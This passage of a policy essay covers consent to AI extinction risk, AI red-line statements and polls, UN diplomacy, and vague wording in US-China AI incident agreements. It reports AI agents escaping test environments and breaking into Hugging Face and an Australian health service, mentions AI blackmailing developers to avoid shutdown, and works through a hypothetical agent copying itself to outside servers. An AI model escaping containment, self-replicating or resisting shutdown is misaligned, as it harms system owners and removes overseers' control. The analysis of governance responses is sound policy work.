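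However, a flat rule against endangering others without their consent would forbid too much. Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people endanger others this way whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu. But drivers impose small and roughly equal risks on one another, and nearly all of them benefit from being allowed to drive. An AI company would impose a much larger risk on people who might get little in return.

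Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would amount to prohibition, so he proposes asking for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A national vote would fall well short of that. If Americans voted to accept a 5 per cent risk of extinction, they would also be accepting it for the 96 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much risk people would accept. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) claims that almost nobody would tolerate a one in ten risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. That is plausible, but it is a journalist's judgement, and Stuart Russell's figure of 1 in 100 million is a computer scientist's. Coleman and colleagues found a 30 per cent threshold for Americans to make extinction the top priority, but Americans might not accept risks below it, because someone can rank healthcare first and still refuse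 to let a company risk their life. A useful survey would describe the possible benefits, offer the option of waiting, and ask for the highest risk people would take.

Even company heads who would refuse to take the risk may feel unable to stop. In Fortune (2026), Stuart Russell says he believes each of the main AI companies' chief executives "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive. If so, the world could take a risk that none of those executives would have chosen.

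A halt also affects people who never agreed to it. Someone with terminal cancer might accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction for a chance of a cure, and a majority vote for delay would overrule them. Häggström requires consent for building superintelligence but not for delaying it, which makes sense if killing people is much worse than failing to save them. Bostrom gives that distinction no weight when he compares building superintelligence to surgery, since dying of heart disease is as bad for the patient as dying on the operating table. But surgeons normally operate only with the patient's consent.

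## Public statements and proposed red lines on AI

Häggström would seek the approval of a solid majority of humanity before anyone builds superintelligence, but nobody has organised such a vote. Public statements are a rough substitute, because they show what people with opposed politics are willing to sign. Campaigners published three large statements between September 2025 and March 2026. All three deal with human control of AI, and none mentions extinction.

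### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The statement warns that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, and that many experts expect meaningful control to become increasingly hard to keep. It also mentions engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation (including of children), threats to security, mass unemployment and human rights violations. It urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

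The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories include former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals. The signatories shown on the campaign's website include no serving head of government and no chief executive of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so most of the people who could put a red line into effect are missing from the list.

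The campaign assumes that states which cannot agree on what AI should do can still agree on what it must never do. On its website, it calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. But not every prohibition is minimal. A ban on mass surveillance limits how governments rule, and they disagree about that as much as about anything. The campaign notes that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, have adopted a text against using AI for mass surveillance. That text is only a recommendation, and the members that adopted it include China, which watches its citizens very closely.

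The call itself contains no specific red line. The website gives ten examples, without endorsing any of them. Four clearly concern survival or loss of control:

- no AI authority over nuclear launches
- no AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction
- no AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation
- no AI systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control

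Two more, on autonomous weapons and on hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, arguably belong with these. The last four concern mass surveillance, AI that poses as a human, harm to children, and superhuman persuasion of large populations.

Signatories therefore agreed that there should be red lines but not where to draw them. The organisers report some convergence since then. They held six workshops in five countries, and the same six dangers came up each time, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety. One campaign convened all the workshops, so this is weaker evidence of convergence than the same list from six unconnected groups would be.

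The website also cites past treaties to show that red lines are possible. One is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on an enormous scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example, because it set up an inspection body that has overseen the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The organisers want an AI treaty to have a similar independent body.

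### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released a 30-word statement. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no deadline and does not specify who would enforce the prohibition.

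The signatories were politically far apart. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The list also includes a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. It does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which did not ask them to stop anything. The White House was also unsympathetic. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

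The signatories seem to want different things. Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, discussed what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". If scientists agreed that they could control a superintelligence, Russell and Bengio might be satisfied, but Moore probably would not. Their agreement is incompletely theorised, and it holds for now because no such scientific consensus exists.

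The statement is close to minimal. Nearly all of it concerns safety and control, although Hardin's press release also lists lost jobs and civil liberties as concerns. The demand for public buy-in goes further than the minimal survival standard. A superintelligence certain to leave humanity alive and in control would meet that standard, but the statement would still forbid it if the public opposed it.

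### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The third text, which the Future of Life Institute announced on 4 March 2026, is much longer. Faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations worked on it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans (Hardin 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*).

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) groups 33 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies. The table sorts them by subject instead and counts each principle once.

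| Subject | Principles | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control and superintelligence | 7 | Off-switches, no self-replicating systems |
| Monopoly, money and political influence | 6 | No AI monopolies, no bailouts |
| Liberty, privacy and legal status | 6 | Rights over personal data, no legal personhood for AI |
| Liability and safety standards | 6 | Criminal penalties for some executives |
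| Children, family and mental health | 5 | No exploitation of children's emotional attachment |
| Honesty about AI | 3 | Labels on AI-generated content |

A generous reader could move three or four more principles into the first row, but most of the declaration would still be about other topics. No principle is mainly about jobs, although the preamble warns that AI could replace people in most of them.

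Some principles would be hard for many people to accept. One is that developers should not design AI systems that deserve personhood, which rules out a future that successionists hope for and some utilitarians would welcome. The preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The principles would also require governments to prohibit superintelligence on roughly the terms of the October statement, regulate chatbots, prevent monopolies and make developers liable for defects.

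By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The signatories again include Bannon and Rice, along with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead AI at Microsoft. The declaration states only that signatories agree with the "spirit" of its principles, so a signature does not mean support for every one. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added that some provisions on liability and competition need more work.

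### A thin core or a bundle of grievances?

Prominent individuals do not seem to need the bundle, since Bannon, Rice, Moore, Bengio and Russell all signed the 30-word statement before they signed the declaration. However, none of them had to give anything up to sign the statement.

Organisations may be different. The announcement of the October statement names only individuals, whereas unions, parents' groups and churches joined the declaration, which covers things they already campaigned for. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported the spirit of the declaration but thought it left too much out. In an attached statement, the institute called work "an essential element of human dignity" and asked for stronger collective bargaining. A union that joins to protect jobs can tolerate a clause about off-switches, as a safety researcher can one about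 monopolies. Political scientists call this kind of exchange logrolling.

The comparison is far from perfect because the institute had more publicity by March, including an advertising campaign of up to $8 million. Still, the declaration is better evidence that people will support human control as part of a package than that they would unite around human control alone.

A government can also grant the popular items in a package and ignore the rest. A few days after the declaration, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on harms from AI companion apps. They planned a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. These measures could help families but would not slow the development of superintelligence.

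### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute released polls with both its statements. In October 2025 it surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was safe and controllable, or ever. According to Transformer, 30 per cent chose never and 34 per cent would allow it once it was confirmed safe. Those who chose never want more than the October statement calls for. Majorities also called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to develop superhuman AI.

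The Future of Life Institute found that only 5 per cent of respondents wanted development as quickly as possible. Its president at the time, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since about three in ten respondents chose neither the quickest development nor a halt, and some of them may have been unsure.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. It weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave more weight to people who passed attention checks. Much of the survey asked respondents to choose between two opposing statements.

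| Preferred statement | Alternative | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans in charge, with strong oversight, protected children, privacy and accountable companies | Fast progress, few heavy rules, markets decide | 80% to 10% |
| Human control, with the ability to stop AI systems | More independence for AI, for speed and scale | 77% to 11% |
| AI should not replace close relationships, and children need extra protection | AI may serve as tutor, coach or companion if users want it | 73% to 15% |
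| Companies responsible for harms | Accountability only for real negligence and fraud | 72% to 15% |
| No monopolies, and shared benefits | Concentration is natural | 69% to 16% |

Pairs like these can make people choose between positions that few of them hold. Someone who wants fast progress and moderate rules has no good answer to the first question. The preferred statement also combines several popular ideas. Suppose 30 per cent of voters care mainly about children, 30 per cent about corporate accountability and 20 per cent about human control. All of them would choose that statement, and pollsters would report that 80 per cent want humans in charge.

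The second pair avoids that problem by asking only about control, but a campaign group wrote both sides. Its case for giving AI more independence relied on speed and scale, which are not the best arguments. An opponent of the group might have written that AI should act without waiting for approval wherever it saves more lives than people do, and that wording would probably have won support from more than 11 per cent.

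Respondents also said whether they agreed with single principles. 85 per cent agreed that humans should have the authority and ability to override AI systems, and 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support, with 9 per cent disagreeing. People tend to agree with statements an interviewer gives them, so these levels may be too high. The difference between them is more informative, and suggests that control is more popular as a general idea than as a ban. Party differences were modest, with 73 per cent of Trump voters and 89 per cent of Harris voters preferring human control in the first pair.

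Other pollsters have found similar caution with different questions. The Pew poll from the same month, in which most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, came from an organisation with no campaign to promote. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whom people would trust to read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Only 3 per cent would rely on AI alone, while 81 per cent wanted both and 14 per cent wanted only a human. Most people apparently want a human involved even when AI is more accurate, which is a problem for supporters of handover. But answers about medical scans are weak evidence of what people would think of a treaty.

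The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) tested whether voters' answers change with the wording of the question. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, and a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban or a free-for-all. Many of these people might also agree with "prohibited until safe" if they had no middle option. Together, the polls are good evidence that Americans want humans in control and rules for AI companies. They are weaker evidence for any particular prohibition, and they do not cover other countries.

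### Red lines at the United Nations

Governments gained more reason to pay attention in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He asked the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid shutdown. *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026) reports that he also wanted independent verification of AI safety and said he would write to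 the companies. Several countries were meanwhile bringing competing proposals to the council.

Two weeks later, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Finland and Norway led the group (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

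On 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France called the meeting, and the speakers included Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bengio rejecting the companies' argument that competition gives them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

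The company heads asked for international cooperation and common testing standards, but the two leading AI powers still disagreed about global governance. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Kratsios warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance", and that China took the opposite position. The article also counts 128 of 194 speeches that mentioned AI in that year's General Assembly debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Governments now take the subject seriously, though many of those speeches were about fair access to AI as well as control.

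On 24 September two organisers of the Global Call joined the group AI Safety Connect in a narrower appeal, the group's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The statement asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors, until people can do it safely. Türk had already asked companies to do the same. The statement argues that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and that governments should replace these with a common threshold that outsiders can verify. It also asks for an independent regulator, access for auditors, and emergency plans, including ways to shut systems down. The proposal is much closer to a specific red line than anything in the Global Call, although nobody has yet settled how much help from AI counts as self-improvement.

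At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Participants at the summit also wanted an initiative to keep advanced AI under human control. But the summit's call to action urged governments and businesses to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Poorer states, like American unions, have their own reasons for joining a coalition on AI safety.

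A framework for managing risk lets governments weigh dangers against benefits, which a red line does not. Guterres reserved absolute language for fewer cases. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he told the Security Council that the decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with human beings alone", and that humans must always control life-and-death decisions. He also repeated his call for states to start negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Guterres is stepping down after ten years in office, so a successor will have to pursue the framework. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call the choice of that successor critical.

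By 5 December 2026, governments had not met the Global Call's deadline for an international agreement on AI red lines with robust enforcement. Guterres's new timetable runs to November 2027. The organisers had also described an easier goal for the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states launching them. The September appeal by national leaders came closest to this goal. By AI Safety Connect's count, more than 27 heads of state and government had joined it, but the campaigners who welcomed the appeal still had to ask the leaders to open negotiations.

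## Vague wording in AI diplomacy

Leaders who call for human control of AI rarely explain what it would require, and sometimes they omit this on purpose. Constructive ambiguity, a term usually credited to the American diplomat Henry Kissinger, is deliberately vague wording that lets parties sign a text they interpret differently.

Suppose two governments promise to keep AI under human control. One takes this to mean that an operator can always switch a system off, and the other that the state decides which systems companies may release. Each signs with its own reading in mind and can tell its public that the other side has accepted that reading. Both gain a forum for further talks, and perhaps a pause in their dispute. The dispute returns when somebody has to apply the text, for example after a company releases a powerful system that has a working off switch but no official approval.

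In an incompletely theorised agreement, the parties agree on a rule but not necessarily on the reasons for it. Constructive ambiguity leaves the rule itself unsettled, so the parties may disagree about whether someone has broken it.

### Twelve years of "meaningful human control"

In 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group, argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over individual attacks by weapons that can find their own targets. The group started from two cases it thought almost everyone would reject: a weapon that nobody controls, and an operator who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening. It left open how much control beyond pressing a button would be enough.

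States began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under a UN convention whose members decide by consensus. Many governments liked the phrase, partly because they could support it without giving up any particular weapon. The main military powers preferred wording that fitted their own plans:

- The United States used the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.
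- Russia accepted that humans should keep control but wanted each state to decide how.
- China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started.

A drone might circle for hours and dive into any enemy radar it detects unless its operator recalls it. On the American reading, the officer who chose the area and launched the drone may have used enough judgment. A stricter campaigner would want a person to approve each target, or at least set tight limits on the area and time. Under China's 2018 definition, the drone is not a fully autonomous weapon, because its operator can recall it.

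In 2019 the members of the convention adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, which state that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles leave out the phrase "meaningful human control". A later draft from the chair of the talks refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "meaningful".

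The vague phrase did help keep rivals talking for twelve years. Many states now favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, an approach almost no one had proposed when the talks began. But in November 2026 António Guterres was still asking states to start negotiating a binding agreement, and armies in Ukraine had been using AI-guided drones for years.

### Four official descriptions of losing control

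Official texts on AI safety have similar gaps. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit in November 2023. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is an expert assessment. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, also from 2025, is technical guidance.

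| Text | Losing control | Severity of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with no definition |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Describes possible outcomes without setting a threshold |
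| EU code of practice | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Lists types of serious incident, with a reporting deadline for each |
| China's Framework 2.0 | AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control | Warns of threats to human survival, and grades risks by setting, capability and scale of use |

Suppose an AI agent copies itself to outside servers. It harms nobody, and engineers shut down every copy after two days.

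Under the Bletchley Declaration, this event is plainly an unintended issue of control, but that classification triggers no particular response. A government that wanted to play the event down could point out that it caused no serious harm, and one that wanted to raise the alarm could reply that the declaration covers *potential* harm.

The event was not a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control fairly easily. But on the first evening, when copies were still running on an unknown number of machines, an official could not have known whether the definition applied. The definition is therefore more useful to researchers reviewing an event afterwards than to anyone deciding whether to alert a minister while it is happening.

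The EU code gives the clearest answer. It lists self-replication among the sources of loss-of-control risk, and it counts it as a serious cybersecurity breach when a model copies its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) outside the developer's control. The company would have to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of finding out, even though nobody was hurt. But if the agent had copied only its software and notes and kept using the model on the developer's computers, the weights would never have left, and the company could argue that it had nothing to report. An agent that had rented the servers with the developer's credit card would be harder still to classify.

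The event closely fits the Chinese framework's description, since the agent copied itself and acquired outside resources. But the framework treats such behavior mainly as a future danger and does not itself require a company to report it. Officials could also rate the risk as low because only one small agent was involved.

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of these texts that both the United States and China have signed, and it is also the vaguest. The EU code does require a message, but it goes to EU authorities in Brussels.

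### Humans and nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed that the United States and China would hold official talks on AI. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this statement, and China's official summary included the same point.

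The Lima statement is short, but on any reading it rules out a system that launches missiles without human approval. It is much less clear whether it allows a system that gives an officer ninety seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Neither government explained how the other could check compliance, and the statement did not commit them to further talks on the subject.

The dialogue then had to start again under Donald Trump. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming talks as the first AI dialogue of his administration.

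### Two texts, one channel

On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the proposal left out export controls on chips, one of the most contentious subjects between the two countries.

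Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later, and each government told its public that the other agreed with it. On the morning of the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's account of the meeting, in which Xi said that people must keep AI under control and Trump said that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it.

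The two governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed on. The American wording in the table comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes the White House, and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
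| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not contain it. The sentences otherwise match almost word for word, so negotiators probably drafted them together and let each side use its own term. The difference has little effect while the Trump administration uses "SI" for all AI. Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). But a later administration might return to the ordinary meaning of superintelligence and argue that a channel for "SI incidents" does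 not cover accidents with less capable systems.

The missing definition of an incident matters more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at once that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The texts appeared less than a week after Bessent made his proposal, so the negotiators may have run out of time rather than chosen constructive ambiguity.

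American officials have since described the channel in several ways. In September Bessent wanted it for incidents that could affect national security. On 10 November he referred to "serious incidents" in a speech, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The published American text does not qualify the word "incidents" in this way. The agent that escaped for two days would be an incident under that text, but it might not be a serious one. Whether it affected national security would depend on whose servers it had reached.

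OpenAI has disclosed a real case that is just as hard to classify. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the channel had existed then, neither text would have made clear whether Washington had to warn Beijing about an American model that had entered an Australian government system.

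Bessent also said in his speech that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that China's public summary listed neither subject. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange, who would staff the channel, or what a government should do after an alert.

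### An agreement without a text

After the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He ranked it among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). But neither government included the agreement in any written statement it released after the talks. According to the Chinese account, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with the agreement but does not mention the military.

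Bessent's words can be read in two ways. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". American and Chinese warships both carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor may have only seconds to react. If the agreement covers any military decision, both navies may already be breaking it. If it covers only major actions, both are probably complying, as is an army that lets drones choose individual targets within an attack that a general has approved.

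International law does not require a promise to be in writing, but without a text it is hard to prove what anyone promised. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The arrangement is weaker in this respect than the Lima statement, which both governments at least published.

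### Is the vagueness worth it?

One defence of vague wording is that negotiators may be unable to agree on anything more precise. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". If the negotiators in September had insisted on defining an incident, they might not have agreed on a channel at all.

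Officials who meet regularly can also build habits that aren't written into an agreement. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable than friendship between two leaders would. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar progression to the UN Security Council. States would first agree on something small, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then set up a global alert system.

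Washington and Beijing have done this in a different order, announcing the alert system first. They moved quickly, agreeing in May to hold talks and in September on a channel. But neither government has published any evidence that officials have used or tested the channel, so it is too early to say that it has built a shared practice.

The case against ambiguity is strongest for emergencies. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

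Some invented numbers show how this could happen. American officials find a Chinese AI agent inside a power company's computers and have heard nothing from Beijing. Before considering the silence, they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent escaped by accident and a 20 per cent chance that somebody sent it. They also assume that China would report 90 per cent of accidents and would never report an attack. The chance of an attack, given the silence, is then

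0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

Suppose, though, that Chinese officials read "incident" more narrowly, as something that has already caused serious damage, and would report only 10 per cent of such accidents. The correct figure is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 22%

The Americans are now far more alarmed than they should be, because they have read a meaning into the silence that China did not intend. Ambiguity becomes dangerous in this way when each side forgets that the other may read the text differently. If the Americans had known that the two sides had never agreed on a definition, they would have learned almost nothing from the silence and stayed close to their original 20 per cent. The channel would have been useless, but it would not have made things worse.

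How soon the parties must settle the postponed dispute also matters. Diplomats in Geneva have been able to argue about "meaningful" for twelve years because no single event forced them to settle it. Two governments dealing with an escaped agent might have a few hours. Leaving the *goal* of the dialogue vague therefore seems reasonable, since officials can work it out over several meetings, but the case for leaving the trigger of an emergency channel vague is much weaker.

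### From words to obligations

A usable rule for the channel could be one sentence long. Each government might promise to warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system has broken into or copied itself onto computers its developer does not control, whether or not it caused harm. This rule would clearly cover the agent that escaped for two days.

The governments might avoid the rule because it would make them report incidents that did not reach the other country. Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the Australian case and about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, although neither company's account involved Chinese computers. American officials might prefer to report only incidents that reach the other country. That rule would be narrower but still clear, and arguing about it now would be far safer than during an incident.

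Besides a definition, each country would need a law that makes developers report an escape quickly to a named office, because private companies usually learn of one before their governments do. The two offices would have to exchange regular test messages, as operators of the 1963 hotline did. They would also need to agree on what a warning contains, such as how to recognise the agent and shut it down, and on what the receiving government does next. Both governments would have to publish the same text in both languages, instead of two lists with different nouns.

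A promise to report incidents is easier to check than a promise about military decisions. Neither side could be sure that the other reported everything, but an agent that breaks into foreign computers leaves traces there, so a government that hid an escape would risk its rival finding out. Two navies could define "major military action" and agree that a responsible officer must have enough time to refuse, but an outsider watching a ship launch a missile cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

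The two leaders are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but they may not want a more exact agreement. The Straits Times notes that Trump accepted the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

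## Whether the existential-risk frame is neutral

Diplomats can leave "human control" vague because they know they disagree about it. Some critics think that the words "humanity" and "survival" also hide disagreements, and that people who use them to make policy bring in values and interests that much of the world does not share.

Critics may object to where the idea of existential risk came from, to what it commits people to, or to who gains and loses when governments act on it. A suspect origin matters least for an agreement. A Catholic and a communist can both support a rule that a utilitarian proposed if each has their own reason to, though they may examine its details more closely. Biased content would do more damage, because people who signed would be endorsing values they reject. Unequal effects can break an agreement even when everyone likes its wording, because those who lose most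 can refuse to sign or stop complying.

### Lost potential

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk, published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field that they later revised as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp 2024). They call the field's dominant approach "techno-utopian" and trace it to total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists think it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human. Strong longtermists think that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future.

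These assumptions affect the definitions. In 2013 Bostrom counted as an existential catastrophe any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology in the same category as one wiped out by nuclear war. They suspect many people would find this wrong.

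Cremer and Kemp offer thin evidence about what people believe. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. The second survey covered only members, so it doesn't establish who in the wider population would like a longer life or a sharper mind. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas, and that an unrepresentative view may still be true.

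Ord's definition leaves "humanity's long-term potential" open. He wants humanity to reduce the risks first, then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot identify threats to a potential they haven't described. They also note that Ord treats a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, which isn't obvious to someone who mainly values virtue, freedom or equality. In one respect they prefer Bostrom's open commitment to transhumanism, because readers can more easily reject values that an author states.

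A defender can reply that people can care a great deal about extinction without holding any of these philosophies. Suppose someone wants Earth to keep a population of eight billion ordinary humans for another 100,000 years, and thinks a future person matters only 1 per cent as much as a living one. If everyone lives to a hundred, that makes eight trillion future lives. At 1 per cent each, they count for as much as 80 billion living people, ten times today's population.

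This person shares the techno-utopian's priority but might want a different policy. They would lose little if nobody ever built superintelligence, whereas a transhumanist might consider a permanent ban a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp criticize Ord for recommending research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping AI development. That criticism no longer applies to everyone who worries about existential risk, since the draft treaty and the Statement on Superintelligence both call for a halt.

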